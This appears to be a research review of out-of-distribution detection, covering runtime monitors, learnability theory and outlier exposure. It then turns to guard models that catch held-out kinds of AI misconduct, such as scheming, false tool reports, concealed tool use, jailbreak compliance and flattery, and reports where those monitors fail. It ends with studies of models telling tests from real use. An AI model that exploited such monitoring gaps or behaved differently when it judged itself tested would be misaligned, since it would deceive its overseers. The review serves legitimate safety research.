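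Likelihood works much better when it is computed on features instead of pixels. Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, trained a small diffusion model on the features that existing networks compute for ImageNet photographs. With features from DINOv2, the average AUROC over four out-of-distribution datasets was 0.93, about the same as the best competing method. With features from another network, MAE, the average was 0.64, and the AUROC on nature photographs was only 0.41. The competing methods also did poorly with MAE. Much of the success therefore comes from using a network whose features already group images by content, and simpler detectors also work with such a network.

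### Catching errors instead of novelty

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, object instead that novelty can be a misleading stand-in for error. It matters to them only in that role, because they study monitors meant to stop wrong predictions in safety-critical systems such as self-driving cars. When they doubled the brightness of CIFAR-10 test images, one classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%. Rejecting all the brightened images would therefore discard about four correct predictions for every wrong one, while accepting all the original images would let through the 6.3% that the classifier got wrong.

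They simulated a perfect OOD detector, one that always agrees with the novelty label, in 54 scenarios that combined 27 foreign datasets with two types of network. When the foreign images belonged to new categories, every prediction on them was wrong by definition, which should favor the detector. It still typically missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors, and all the errors it missed were on familiar images. It missed more when the foreign images were altered versions of familiar ones.

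The 7% figure depends on the tests containing many foreign images. Suppose the classifier with 93.7% accuracy receives 1,000,000 images, of which 1,000 show new categories. It misclassifies all 1,000 of those and about 62,900 of the familiar ones. A perfect novelty detector would catch less than 2% of all the errors.

Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors on detecting foreign inputs and on detecting errors, and the results differed. A monitor called Outside-the-Box clearly caught the largest share of errors but showed no such advantage in detecting foreign inputs. Someone who wanted to prevent errors could therefore pick the wrong monitor by relying on OOD results.

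Guérin also co-authored a later paper, *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026), which treats the two goals as complementary. Dario and colleagues reserve "OOD monitor" for methods that examine only the input and related data. By their definition, most methods that the literature calls OOD detectors, including softmax, energy and Mahalanobis scores, monitor the model. This agrees with Li and colleagues' diagnosis, but Dario and colleagues consider such methods useful because they can warn that the model is about to make a mistake.

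They tested the combination on a system that finds the runway in images taken from a landing aircraft. The input monitor checked simple properties such as brightness and saturation, the model monitor checked internal features, and a third monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and angle were within the system's design limits. All percentages in the table are shares of the 2,212 test images.

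| Monitors in use | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% |
| Input | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Model | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| Input and model | 7.1% | 13.1% | 20.2% |
| Input, model and operating limits | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% |

The input and model monitors caught mostly different errors, so the benefit of using both was nearly the sum of their separate benefits. Their strengths also differed. When Dario and colleagues added mild random noise to the images, the system failed on 31.9% of them. The input monitor caught all of these failures, but only by rejecting almost every image, while the model monitor caught about one in eight.

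Guérin and colleagues recommend monitoring errors directly because errors are easy to compute when a dataset has correct labels. That argument has a limit when the goal is to recognize an unfamiliar context. A developer can't compute the assistant's errors in the hospital without first deciding who may see Hale's appointments, but can label the context as novel without making that decision.

### Alarms only for harmful shifts

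Some monitors aim for a middle course, raising an alarm only when a change in the data makes the model perform worse, without needing the correct answers. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, propose one called D3M. It judges batches of inputs in three steps:

1. During training, the model learns a range of plausible predictions for each input as well as a main prediction.
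2. On batches of familiar data, the monitor draws many alternative sets of predictions from that range. For each batch, it records the largest share of inputs on which any alternative set disagrees with the main predictions.
3. In use, it computes the same number for a new batch and raises an alarm if the result is high compared with the familiar batches, for instance in the top 10%.

Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on a model that uses hospital records to predict whether a patient will die within 14 days. They trained the model on data from before 2018 and applied it to data from later half-year periods. Its performance barely changed, and D3M raised few alarms. In another test, they trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and gave it growing proportions of patients from other age groups. Its performance dropped, and D3M detected the change about as well as the best alternatives.

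D3M's results on small batches are less consistent. On a heart disease dataset where the model was known to perform worse in new hospitals, D3M detected this decline in 69% of tests with 50 patients, with a standard deviation of 33 points between runs. Detectron, an older method, detected it in 82% of tests, with much less variation. But unlike D3M, Detectron needs the original training data during monitoring, which matters when those data are patient records.

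D3M relies on disagreement among alternative predictions, so it can miss errors that all of them share. Like any monitor that uses only the inputs, it also can't detect a change that affects only the correct answers. Nguyen and colleagues' guarantees therefore depend on assumptions about how the data and the correct answers change.

### Weak detectors and faulty tests

The standard scores are still useful. Li and colleagues acknowledge that simple methods such as maximum softmax probability remain highly competitive, and that larger models with broader training generally detect foreign inputs better. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* found high AUROCs across detectors for several kinds of foreign images, but the scores for the different kinds overlapped heavily. A high score for a hospital request might therefore show that something is unusual,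 but not whether it is the file format or the presence of patients.

Imperfect scores can also improve other safeguards. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) tested guard models, which check language models' behavior for signs of misalignment. Combining these guard models with perplexity and Mahalanobis scores raised the average share of misaligned behavior caught by 7 percentage points, with gains on every dataset but one.

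How well a detector works depends on the model it is applied to. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) applied 21 detectors to 56 networks of the same type, each trained differently. Average detection first improved and then declined as the networks' accuracy on familiar images increased, and the pattern differed between detectors. A good published result is therefore weak evidence that a detector will work on a different model.

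When a detector does poorly, the cause may be the score, the features or the test. *MOOD* (2026), a benchmark for models that predict the properties of materials, separates the first two with a method like Li and colleagues' oracle. In some tasks, a classifier trained on both familiar and foreign examples reached AUROCs between 0.7 and 1.0, while the best ordinary detector stayed near 0.5 or 0.6. The features in those tasks contained the difference, so a better score could in principle use it. In other tasks, the trained classifier was also close to chance, so only a model with different features would help. Detectors also tended to do better where the model's predictions worsened more, which gives some support for using novelty as a warning of error.

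*Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) reports that one benchmark was faulty because its foreign set included a category from the training data. A detector lost points for correctly recognizing those images as familiar. Correcting the test raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911.

The dogs that looked like cats, by contrast, were correctly labeled as novel, since the classifier had never trained on dogs. The detector failed because the classifier's features did not represent the difference between dogs and cats. A developer could use the same label to train a network that does represent it. Li and colleagues recommend a similar approach, using methods that estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. They consider an explicit "anything else" category the most natural way to do this, but only if its training examples are representative of the foreign inputs the model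 will later receive.

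## Does training on labelled novelty carry over to new kinds of novelty?

Training on labeled novelty carries over best to new inputs that resemble the training examples. If a developer trains the office assistant to recognize hospital requests as unfamiliar, it may also recognize requests from a dental clinic, but there is less reason to expect it to recognize requests from a law court. No training method can guarantee more than this without assumptions about which inputs will come next.

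### Two worlds with the same training data

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves that no method trained only on familiar data can learn to detect every kind of foreign input. Detection counts as learnable here if the method's error approaches that of the best available detector as the training data grow, whatever the familiar and foreign sources are.

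Two imaginary worlds show why this is unreasonable to expect. The question "Where is Hale at three?" made up 2% of office requests, 8% of ward requests and 0.5% of warehouse requests. In both worlds, half of the assistant's requests will be foreign, but the foreign ones will come from the ward in one world and from the warehouse in the other. The office records are the same in both worlds, so any given method produces the same detector in each.

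If the detector flags the question, it wrongly flags the office's version, which accounts for 1% of all requests in either world. If it lets the question pass, it misses the foreign version, which accounts for 4% of all requests in the ward world but only 0.25% in the warehouse world. The best policy is therefore to flag the question in the ward world and pass it in the warehouse world. One detector can't do both, and more office records won't help, because they would also be the same in both worlds.

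Fang and colleagues rule out such conflicts with a compatibility condition. For each familiar source, a single detector must come close to the best possible results on that source's data and on every foreign source that could accompany it. They prove that detection is learnable if and only if this condition holds, assuming that there are finitely many possible familiar sources and that the inputs lie in a bounded region.

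The condition can fail even if the developer knows that the foreign requests will come from the ward. As the earlier reward calculation showed, the best response to the question about Hale also depends on the proportion of foreign requests, which the office records contain no information about.

AUROC doesn't depend on the proportion, but a similar conflict remains. Suppose office staff ask both "Where is Hale at three?" and "Is room 4 free?", while every foreign request is the first question in one world and the second in the other. The best ranking for each world puts that world's foreign question above everything else, so no single ranking is best in both.

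*GradPCA* (2025) includes a theorem that for any detector and any familiar source, some foreign source makes the detector no better than random guessing. For example, the foreign source could produce only inputs that the detector accepts as familiar.

### Assuming that familiar and foreign inputs never coincide

Fang and colleagues show that assuming no input could come from both sources is still not enough for neural networks of a fixed size if there are infinitely many possible inputs. The assumption would hold if, for example, every hospital request contained a patient number and no office request did.

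Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, show that it isn't enough for any method. Their proof also uses worlds that a method can't distinguish using its training data. In a simplified version, the familiar inputs in the first world are numbers between 0 and 1, all equally likely. The second world is the same except for a tiny gap that contains no familiar inputs, and every foreign input is the same number inside that gap.

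If the gap is one millionth wide, 1,000 training examples from the first world have a 99.9% chance of missing it and so looking just like examples from the second. A detector that accepts the number in the gap would accept every foreign input in the second world. But the gap could be anywhere, so a detector that is safe in all such worlds has to reject almost every number it hasn't already seen, including almost all new familiar ones. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that if a share π of the inputs is foreign, no method can keep its expected error below π(1 − π) in every world of this kind. When half the inputs are foreign, this bound is 25%.

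Detection becomes learnable under stronger assumptions. Fang and colleagues show that a large enough network can succeed if familiar and unfamiliar inputs come from sources that never overlap and the number of possible inputs is finite. With enough examples, a detector can cover nearly all the familiar inputs and flag everything else. Text meets the finiteness condition if requests have a maximum length, but the guarantee is of little practical use because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ different requests of just ten tokens.

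A more useful assumption is that every foreign input lies at least some minimum distance from every familiar one. Fang and colleagues show that if the inputs also lie in a bounded region, a detector based on the distance to the nearest training examples can succeed. They leave open the harder case, where foreign inputs are close to familiar ones, and conclude that no single algorithm will work in every case.

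### How much familiar data is enough

Garov and Chaudhuri turn several of the negative results into positive ones by relaxing the definition of learnability. The stricter definition, uniform learnability, requires a fixed number of training examples to be enough for every familiar source. Non-uniform learnability lets the method keep collecting examples until it has enough, so a complicated familiar source may require more than a simple one. The number still can't depend on the foreign source, because the method gets no examples from it.

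When a known distance τ separates the two sources, their basic method accepts an input if it lies within τ of a training example and flags it otherwise. It never accepts a foreign input, because all foreign inputs are farther than τ from every training example. Its only mistakes are false alarms about familiar inputs in areas the training examples don't yet cover, and these become rarer as examples accumulate.

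| Assumption about the two sources | Learnable if the amount of data can vary? | Learnable with an amount fixed in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| They never overlap | No | No |
| A known minimum distance separates them | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a known maximum size |
| They never overlap, and the density of one of them changes only gradually | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a known maximum size |
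| They never overlap, and the familiar region is convex | No, in two or more dimensions | No, in two or more dimensions |
| The same, and the familiar source has a density | Yes | No, in two or more dimensions |

The third row is the most encouraging for near detection. The density of foreign inputs is zero wherever familiar ones occur. If that density can rise only gradually outside those regions, few foreign inputs can be close to familiar ones, even without a strict gap between the two.

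A convex region contains every point on the straight line between any two of its points. A detector can therefore draw the tightest convex boundary around its training examples and accept everything inside. This method fails if nearly all the familiar data lie exactly on a circle. The boundary around a finite sample is then a polygon that touches the circle only at its corners, so it leaves out almost all the other familiar inputs. Requiring the familiar data to have a probability density rules this out, because the probability of landing exactly on the circle is then zero.

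Even the positive results can require enormous amounts of data. For the distance-based method, Garov and Chaudhuri divide the familiar region into small cells and require training examples in every cell that holds a significant share of the data. If the region's maximum size is ten times the minimum distance between the sources, their upper limit on the number of cells is 800 for two-dimensional inputs and about 10¹⁸ for ten-dimensional inputs. The features in a modern network have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, although real data usually fill only a small part of that space.

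Both theories also concern the worst case, as if an opponent chose the sources after seeing the method. Garov and Chaudhuri point out that benchmarks have no such opponent and suggest studying average performance instead. They acknowledge that their results still don't explain why detectors do well on so many different benchmarks.

### Training on sample outliers

A developer can collect some unfamiliar examples as well as familiar ones. But labeled requests from the ward only show how to treat "Where is Hale at three?" there, because the best answer would be different in the warehouse.

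The most common way to use foreign examples is outlier exposure, which dates to 2018. It keeps the classifier's original categories and adds a second term to the training loss:

L = E_in[ℓ(f(x), y)] + w · E_out[ℓ(f(x′), u)]

The first term is the usual training loss, which trains the classifier f to give each familiar input x its correct label y. The second term trains f to match the target u, which gives every category the same probability, on the sample foreign inputs x′. The penalty ℓ is cross-entropy, which is large when f gives low probability to categories that have high probability in the target, and w sets how much the foreign examples count.

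Suppose the assistant's classifier gives a foreign request probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 for booking, cancellation and question. The penalty is about 3.08, and it falls to its minimum of 1.10 when all three probabilities are equal. Training with this penalty should give foreign requests a low maximum softmax probability, which makes that score better at detecting them.

Researchers train a model on labelled outliers in the hope that it will learn rules of thumb that also work on outliers it has never seen, according to *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), which tests detectors on photographs of plant diseases. Developers of driving systems have the same hope when they paste objects from general photo collections into street scenes. *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (2025) suggests that this might teach a broad notion of "objectness", which would help with any unexpected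 obstacle. But it notes that methods use different outliers and that little research examines how much the choice matters.

The choice of training outliers can greatly affect detection. *RODEO* (2025) compares training with a fixed set of ImageNet photographs as outliers against training with outliers adapted to each familiar dataset. On CIFAR-10, which also consists of everyday photographs, the two approaches have detection scores of 87.3 and 87.4. On CT scans of the head, the fixed photographs give a score of 61.8, compared with 87.3 for the adapted outliers. Adaptation also raises scores by 7 to 17 points on the other three medical datasets, but slightly lowers the score on MVTec. For the office assistant, this suggests that slightly altered calendar requests might be better training outliers than random text from the web.

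Li and colleagues object that a classifier trained with outlier exposure still has only the familiar categories to choose from. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, outlier exposure improved detection on most benchmarks with new categories, but not on handwritten digits, which looked very different from the training outliers. This fits their earlier finding that features identifying one foreign dataset often fail to identify another.

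Outlier exposure also reduced the classifier's accuracy on familiar images, and by more than 10% on altered versions of them. Li and colleagues attribute this to training the model to be uncertain about a wide range of inputs. An assistant trained the same way might hesitate over an ordinary booking because its format is unusual, even though the correct response is the same.

Li and colleagues also tested an "anything else" category. They trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with pictures of cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. The network correctly put bottles and cans in the extra category but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups or skyscrapers. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* treats an extra category as "an upper bound of sorts" on what a detector can achieve when the developer already has labeled examples of the foreign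 data.

### Held-out kinds of misconduct

For language models, the closest large test comes from *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, by Feng, Srivastava and colleagues. Their benchmark, Misalignment Out Of Distribution (MOOD), measures whether a monitor trained to recognize some kinds of misconduct by an AI system can also catch other kinds. It is unrelated to the materials benchmark of the same name.

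Commercial guard models are hard to test in this way because they have already trained on huge collections of safety data, so an apparently new kind of misconduct may be familiar to them. Feng and colleagues instead trained their own guard models on a restricted set of 85,164 conversations labeled safe or unsafe. They deliberately left out seven kinds of misconduct:

- complying with prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions (jailbreaks)
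- giving users false accounts of what a software tool did
- using tools without telling the user
- writing insecure code
- planning to cause harm while avoiding detection (scheming)
- flattering users instead of answering truthfully
- giving advice meant to control the user

The first four involve unusual prompts. The last three pair ordinary prompts with unusual replies.

Feng and colleagues checked the separation by having another language model look for each kind of misconduct in samples of the training and test data. It found the relevant behavior in at least 92.8% of each test sample and usually in less than 1% of the training samples. The highest figure for training data was 7.8%, for controlling advice, and the researchers attribute most matches in the training data to mistakes by the checking model. The language models underlying the monitors had probably encountered similar material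 in their earlier, much broader training, but Feng and colleagues argue that models learn what counts as misconduct mainly in later training, which the benchmark controls.

Feng and colleagues set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged 1% of familiar, safe conversations, then measured how much misconduct it caught. They also added two detectors trained only on safe conversations, one using perplexity and the other using the Mahalanobis distance of the guard model's internal features. The combined score is the guard model's score plus a weighted novelty score. They chose the largest weight that didn't make the monitor worse at catching familiar misconduct, so they never tuned it on the held-out kinds of misconduct.

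The table shows the share of misconduct caught by monitors based on Gemma 2 9B, a language model with 9 billion parameters.

| Type of conversation | Guard model alone | With Mahalanobis | With Mahalanobis and perplexity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Familiar misconduct | 90.8% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| False accounts of tool use | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Concealed tool use | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
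| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling advice | 82.7% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average of all eight rows | 38.8% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

The published averages cover eight rows, including familiar misconduct. Over the seven held-out kinds alone, adding both detectors raises the average share of misconduct caught from 31.3% to 39.2%. This improvement is similar to the published one, but the monitor still misses about three-fifths of the misconduct. With a stricter threshold that flags only 0.5% of familiar, safe conversations, the gain in the eight-row average shrinks to about 2 percentage points.

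Perplexity is poor at detecting false accounts of tool use because it averages over the whole conversation. Suppose a conversation has 500 tokens. The ten in which the model misleads the user each have a probability of 1/1,024, and the other 490 each have a probability of 1/4. The perplexity is about 4.5, only slightly above the 4 it would be without those ten tokens. If half the tokens in a flattering reply have a probability of 1/1,024 and the rest have a probability of 1/4, its perplexity is 64.

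The Mahalanobis detector has a different weakness. When Feng and colleagues plotted the internal features of a larger guard model, familiar conversations lay mostly along a line from safe to unsafe. Flattery and controlling advice also fell near this line, so the detector added relatively little. Its relative gains were larger for conversations about tools and insecure code, which were farther from the line, but detection rates remained low. Feng and colleagues suggest that the features may blur differences that didn't matter in training, much as the earlier animal classifier failed to separate dogs from cats.

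They also tried using five guard models together, expecting the models' scores to differ from one another on unfamiliar conversations. This slightly lowered the average, to 37.1%, because the scores were highly correlated and the models tended to miss the same conversations.

Adding both detectors improved the eight-row average for all six models tested, by 0.4 to 7.5 percentage points depending on the model. With both detectors, the smallest model in one family, at 1.5 billion parameters, scored 36.7%, slightly better than the 36.0% for a guard model about 20 times larger without them. Without a detector, every guard model caught 0.0% of insecure code, regardless of size. The largest model tested had 32 billion parameters, so these results may not apply to monitors built on the much more capable models available in late 2026.

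### Does more varied training help?

A developer might respond by training the guard model on more kinds of misconduct. Feng and colleagues tested this by adding some of the held-out kinds to the training data and measuring performance on the rest. The labels mark conversations as safe or unsafe, not as familiar or unfamiliar, but the experiment still shows whether training on some unusual cases helps with others.

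Some of the improvement could come from simple resemblance. For instance, training on concealed tool use raised the detection of false accounts of tool use from 0.6% to 28.4%, which is unsurprising because both involve deception about tools. To find out whether variety has a benefit of its own, Feng and colleagues compared two arrangements. When scheming is the target, for example, they work as follows:

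- **Union:** Six guard models each train on the original data plus one of the other six kinds of misconduct. A scheming conversation counts as caught if any of the six models flags it.
- **All-but-one:** A single guard model trains on the original data plus all six other kinds.

Both arrangements can benefit from a kind of misconduct that resembles scheming, but only the single model can learn something from the combination that it wouldn't learn from any one kind alone. If it does much better than the union, variety itself probably helped.

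| Target, using Gemma 2 9B | Original training | Union | All-but-one |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 68.6% | 61.2% |
| False accounts of tool use | 0.6% | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| Concealed tool use | 2.8% | 23.5% | 40.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 58.4% | 81.6% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 58.8% | 58.2% |
| Controlling advice | 82.7% | 90.7% | 88.5% |

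Variety clearly helped with scheming and concealed tool use. Elsewhere, the single model did about as well as the union or somewhat worse. The single model beat the union on scheming with all six underlying models, but the other results were inconsistent. With the 32-billion-parameter model, for example, the single model caught only 7.3% of false accounts of tool use, compared with 27.8% for the union. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't rely on varied training data alone.

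However, the comparison somewhat favors the union. Each of its six models is allowed to flag 1% of familiar, safe conversations, so together they could flag up to 6% if they made different mistakes, while the single model is limited to 1%. The union's looser limit could explain the difference where the single model is only slightly behind.

The single models with varied training also caught more of the held-out misconduct than the original guard model did with both novelty detectors, an average of 51.8% compared with 39.2%. Resemblance between the kinds of misconduct explains part of the difference, but a developer can benefit from that resemblance too. The detectors' advantage is that they need no examples of misconduct beyond the original training data.

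### False alarms about Swahili

A detector that responds to novelty will also flag unfamiliar but harmless conversations. To measure this, Feng and colleagues machine-translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili and ran the monitors on them with the same thresholds as before.

The guard model alone flagged none of the 500 conversations. Adding perplexity raised the figure to 10.9%, and adding the Mahalanobis detector instead raised it to 98.4% (492 conversations). The detector correctly flagged these conversations as unlike its training data, but because it flagged almost all of them, it was nearly useless for finding misconduct among them.

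The 1% limit on false alarms applies only to familiar conversations, so even a small amount of such traffic can add many more. Suppose the monitor checks 1,000,000 safe conversations, of which 10,000 are in Swahili. It wrongly flags about 9,900 familiar conversations and 9,840 Swahili ones, so 1% of the traffic causes about half the false alarms.

Feng and colleagues then added 20 safe Swahili conversations to the data the detector learns to treat as familiar. The share flagged fell from 98.4% to 7.6%, while the average share of misconduct caught stayed at 44.8%. They take this as evidence that developers can easily remove false alarms after checking that the conversations are harmless.

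So few examples may have been enough because Mahalanobis distance discounts differences in directions where the training data vary, and even a small, distant group adds a lot of variation in its own direction. Suppose 20 of 20,000 training conversations sit together at a point far from all the others. However far away that point is, its squared distance can't exceed 999. Feng and colleagues report typical distances of 50 to 100, or 2,500 to 10,000 when squared, so the detector would no longer flag the group as unusual.

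A less sensitive approach caused far fewer false alarms to begin with. Feng and colleagues asked a language model to state how certain it was about whether a conversation was acceptable, and combined its answer with the guard model's score. With Gemma 2 9B, this monitor caught 41.2% of misconduct on average and flagged only 1.1% of the Swahili conversations. But with the smallest models, the extra question barely helped or made the monitor slightly worse.

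The correction with 20 examples should also reduce novelty alarms on harmful Swahili conversations, because it makes the language familiar without training the detector to recognize which Swahili conversations are acceptable. The guard model would then have to catch the harmful ones largely on its own. The benchmark includes no harmful conversations in Swahili, so it can't measure how many would get through.

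## Can language models tell a test from real use?

When asked, many language models can tell tests from real use better than chance, but much of this ability seems to depend on what tests usually look like. Researchers know the correct answers because they run the tests themselves and collect records of real use. Labeling text as familiar or unfamiliar to a model is much harder because its training data have no clear boundary.

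### What is outside the training data?

Developers train language models in stages. Pretraining covers much of the web, while later training uses far less material, such as sample conversations that show how an assistant should respond. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) also describes a middle stage that refines a model's abilities with selected high-quality data.

What counts as "outside the training data" depends on the stage of training. The exact text "Hale, oncology, 15:00" may never have appeared anywhere, but that is true of almost any new calendar entry. Pretraining almost certainly included plenty of text about hospital appointments, though later training may not have included any examples of an assistant handling one. That gap matters most when the assistant must decide who may see Hale's entry.

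Outsiders can rarely check any of this because, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, the mixture of training data is usually opaque. Shi and colleagues looked for open models with public data from all three stages and found only OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, two generations of one family.

Researchers often work around the problem by choosing a smaller set of data to count as familiar, as Feng and colleagues did. In *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on a chosen in-distribution dataset. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) describes a toy model trained from scratch on simple stories that should contain no typing errors, so that misspelled words would be new to it. Both approaches give usable labels, but neither shows what is new to a commercial model.

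### The trouble with "seen" and "unseen"

Membership inference is the task of judging whether a text was in a model's training data. Its labels, "seen" and "unseen", appear to mark which texts are new relative to the pretraining data. Researchers often assign these labels by date. For example, the WikiMIA dataset treats older Wikipedia passages as seen and passages about events after the model's training as unseen.

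*SoK* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2024) showed how little such labels can reveal about a model. A simple classifier trained to separate the two groups by counting words, without using the language model, reached an AUROC of 0.99 on new WikiMIA passages. The membership test introduced with the dataset, which does use the language model, had reached only 0.74 on one large model. The classifier's most useful words included years such as 2014 and 2023.

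Removing the obvious clues didn't stop the word counter from telling seen texts from unseen ones. In one collection of old books, the two groups had similar original publication dates, but the word counter separated them almost perfectly because the website that hosted the books had changed the standard text at their beginning and end. After the researchers cut the first and last 10% of each book, the AUROC was still 0.89, partly because older uploads kept more old-fashioned spellings. The AUROC was lower for abstracts of scientific papers, at 0.60, with words such as "github" suggesting a change in topics.

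*LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) describes a more direct check. It compares Wikipedia articles held out from a model's training with articles written after 2023. The model had trained on neither group, but the membership tests still separated them because the articles came from different periods.

Randomly dividing the data before training removes these differences. When Meeus and colleagues applied several membership tests to data from such a split, none did significantly better than chance. But web text is repetitive, so even a random split leaves some of the same passages on both sides. In one dataset, an average of 32.5% of the seven-token sequences in "unseen" Wikipedia articles also appeared in the training data. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) concludes that such overlap makes the distinction between seen and unseen text fuzzy.

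Filtering out the overlapping texts can bring back the original problem, because the remaining texts are unusual. On biomedical papers, strict filtering raised the word counter's AUROC from 0.48 to 0.78.

Shi and colleagues tried to control both problems. They matched seen and unseen texts on wording, and on date and quality where they could, and removed unseen texts that overlapped too much with the training data. A word counter then scored an AUROC of 0.50, which is chance. The best of 18 membership tests averaged only 0.68 across four sizes of OLMo 2, although several tests did much better on collections of math problems. Without the matching, some AUROCs were higher and others lower, with differences of up to 0.42.

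Labels that record whether a text was in a model's training data are not a good check on whether the model recognizes an unfamiliar context. In a well-controlled dataset, the unseen texts come from the same kind of source as the seen ones, so the task measures memory for particular texts. In a poorly controlled dataset, they come from a different kind of source, but anyone can detect that difference without knowing what the model trained on.

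### Tests and real use

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. It is the best-studied labeled task about a model's own circumstances, but it doesn't measure whether those circumstances are familiar. The two distinctions can combine in any way:

| | Familiar to the assistant | Unfamiliar to the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| **Test** | A published exam question that was in its training data | A simulated hospital |
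| **Real use** | An ordinary office booking | The first request from a real ward |

An assistant could therefore correctly identify a test because it remembers the question, which is close to the opposite of noticing something new.

The 2024 Situational Awareness Dataset, by Laine and colleagues, covers seven kinds of knowledge that a model might have about its situation. It includes an early version of this task, in which models judge whether short excerpts come from testing or deployment. In 2025, Needham and colleagues built a benchmark specifically for the task, with 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. The best of nine leading models reached an AUROC of 0.83 overall, and scores were as high as 0.95 on transcripts of models acting as agents, for instance by using software tools.

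*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) updated this work with newer tests and more varied records of real use. Its main collection has 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. The tests include coding tasks, science questions and attempts to elicit harmful behavior. The transcripts from real use include public chats and coding sessions.

The procedure has three steps:

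1. A model reads a transcript and answers a question about it, such as whether it came from a benchmark or from production use.
2. The researchers repeat this with up to five questions, which they choose separately for each model from a list of 20, using a fifth of the transcripts.
3. The transcript's score is the share of answers that call it a test.

The 12 models' AUROCs ranged from 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) to 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). The newest model scored highest in each of the three closed-source families. Choosing questions for each model raised the AUROC by up to 0.08 over Needham and colleagues' fixed set, so a low score can partly reflect poorly chosen questions.

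Different questions about the same transcripts can produce opposite answers. GPT-5.4 almost always answered that a set of coding tests came from a benchmark, but when asked about the motivation behind them, it almost never answered that they were meant to measure performance. Models also disagreed about a request for a financial spreadsheet that included the sentence "We will also grade your final message." Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro treated the sentence as decisive evidence of a test, while GPT-5.4 answered that real workflows also include review.

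### The influence of whoever wrote the transcript

A transcript contains a model's replies as well as the user's requests, and those replies affect the score. To measure this effect, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues ran a separate experiment in which six models judged real coding sessions produced by each of the six. Because every session was real, which model produced it should have made no difference, but it accounted for 11.25% of the variance in the scores. Every judge rated the sessions with Claude Opus 4.5 as most like real use.

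Opus 4.5's users might have made more natural requests. To check, the researchers kept only the first request from each session and replaced the original reply with one written by the judge. The requests from Opus 4.5's users then looked the most like tests, so the writing style of the model's replies had outweighed the evidence in the requests.

When a benchmark takes its tests and its real transcripts from different models, a model could tell them apart by style. For example, if most of the real transcripts came from Claude, a model could score well by recognizing Claude's style. The researchers reduced this problem by partly adjusting the scores for differences between model families and between chats and agent tasks. The adjustment raised the AUROC of the six models they checked by 0.03 to 0.07.

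Models can also raise many false alarms despite a good AUROC. In the experiment with coding sessions, models mistook real sessions for tests in about half of the answers. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports similar suspicion even when models were told in their instructions that they were in real use. They put the probability of a test at between 15% and 55%.

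### Format or context?

Many tests use multiple-choice questions or tidy word problems, while real users tend to write more casually. A model could use this difference to tell a test from real use without working out what a request is for.

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, examined this question with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations. Devbunova trained a probe on one model with 8 billion parameters in the usual way, by contrasting benchmark questions with casual requests from real users. Devbunova then tested the probe on real requests rewritten as benchmark questions and on opening lines from a dialogue dataset, which stood in for casually worded tests. A second probe was trained on examples from all four groups, so format no longer indicated whether an example was a test.

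| Type of prompt | Usual probe: share called tests | Probe trained on all four groups: share called tests |
|---|---:|---:|
| Benchmark question | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Casually worded test | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Casual real request | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Real request rewritten as a benchmark question | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe had learned to detect the benchmark format. Layout mattered more than style, since rewriting real requests in a formal, academic tone without changing their structure had almost no effect.

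The second probe did much better, and Devbunova takes this as evidence that a signal about context exists. That conclusion is less secure because the examples used to check the probe came from the same four groups as its training examples, and each group had a distinct origin. The probe might have learned to recognize the dialogue dataset, for instance, without detecting anything about testing.

In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) found that models' answers have the same weakness as the usual probe. They tested 37 open models on chat transcripts from Needham and colleagues' benchmark. The best model had an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for humans. On Devbunova's four groups, the best AUROC was only 0.622. One version of Gemma 2 fell from 0.676 to 0.508, which is almost exactly chance.

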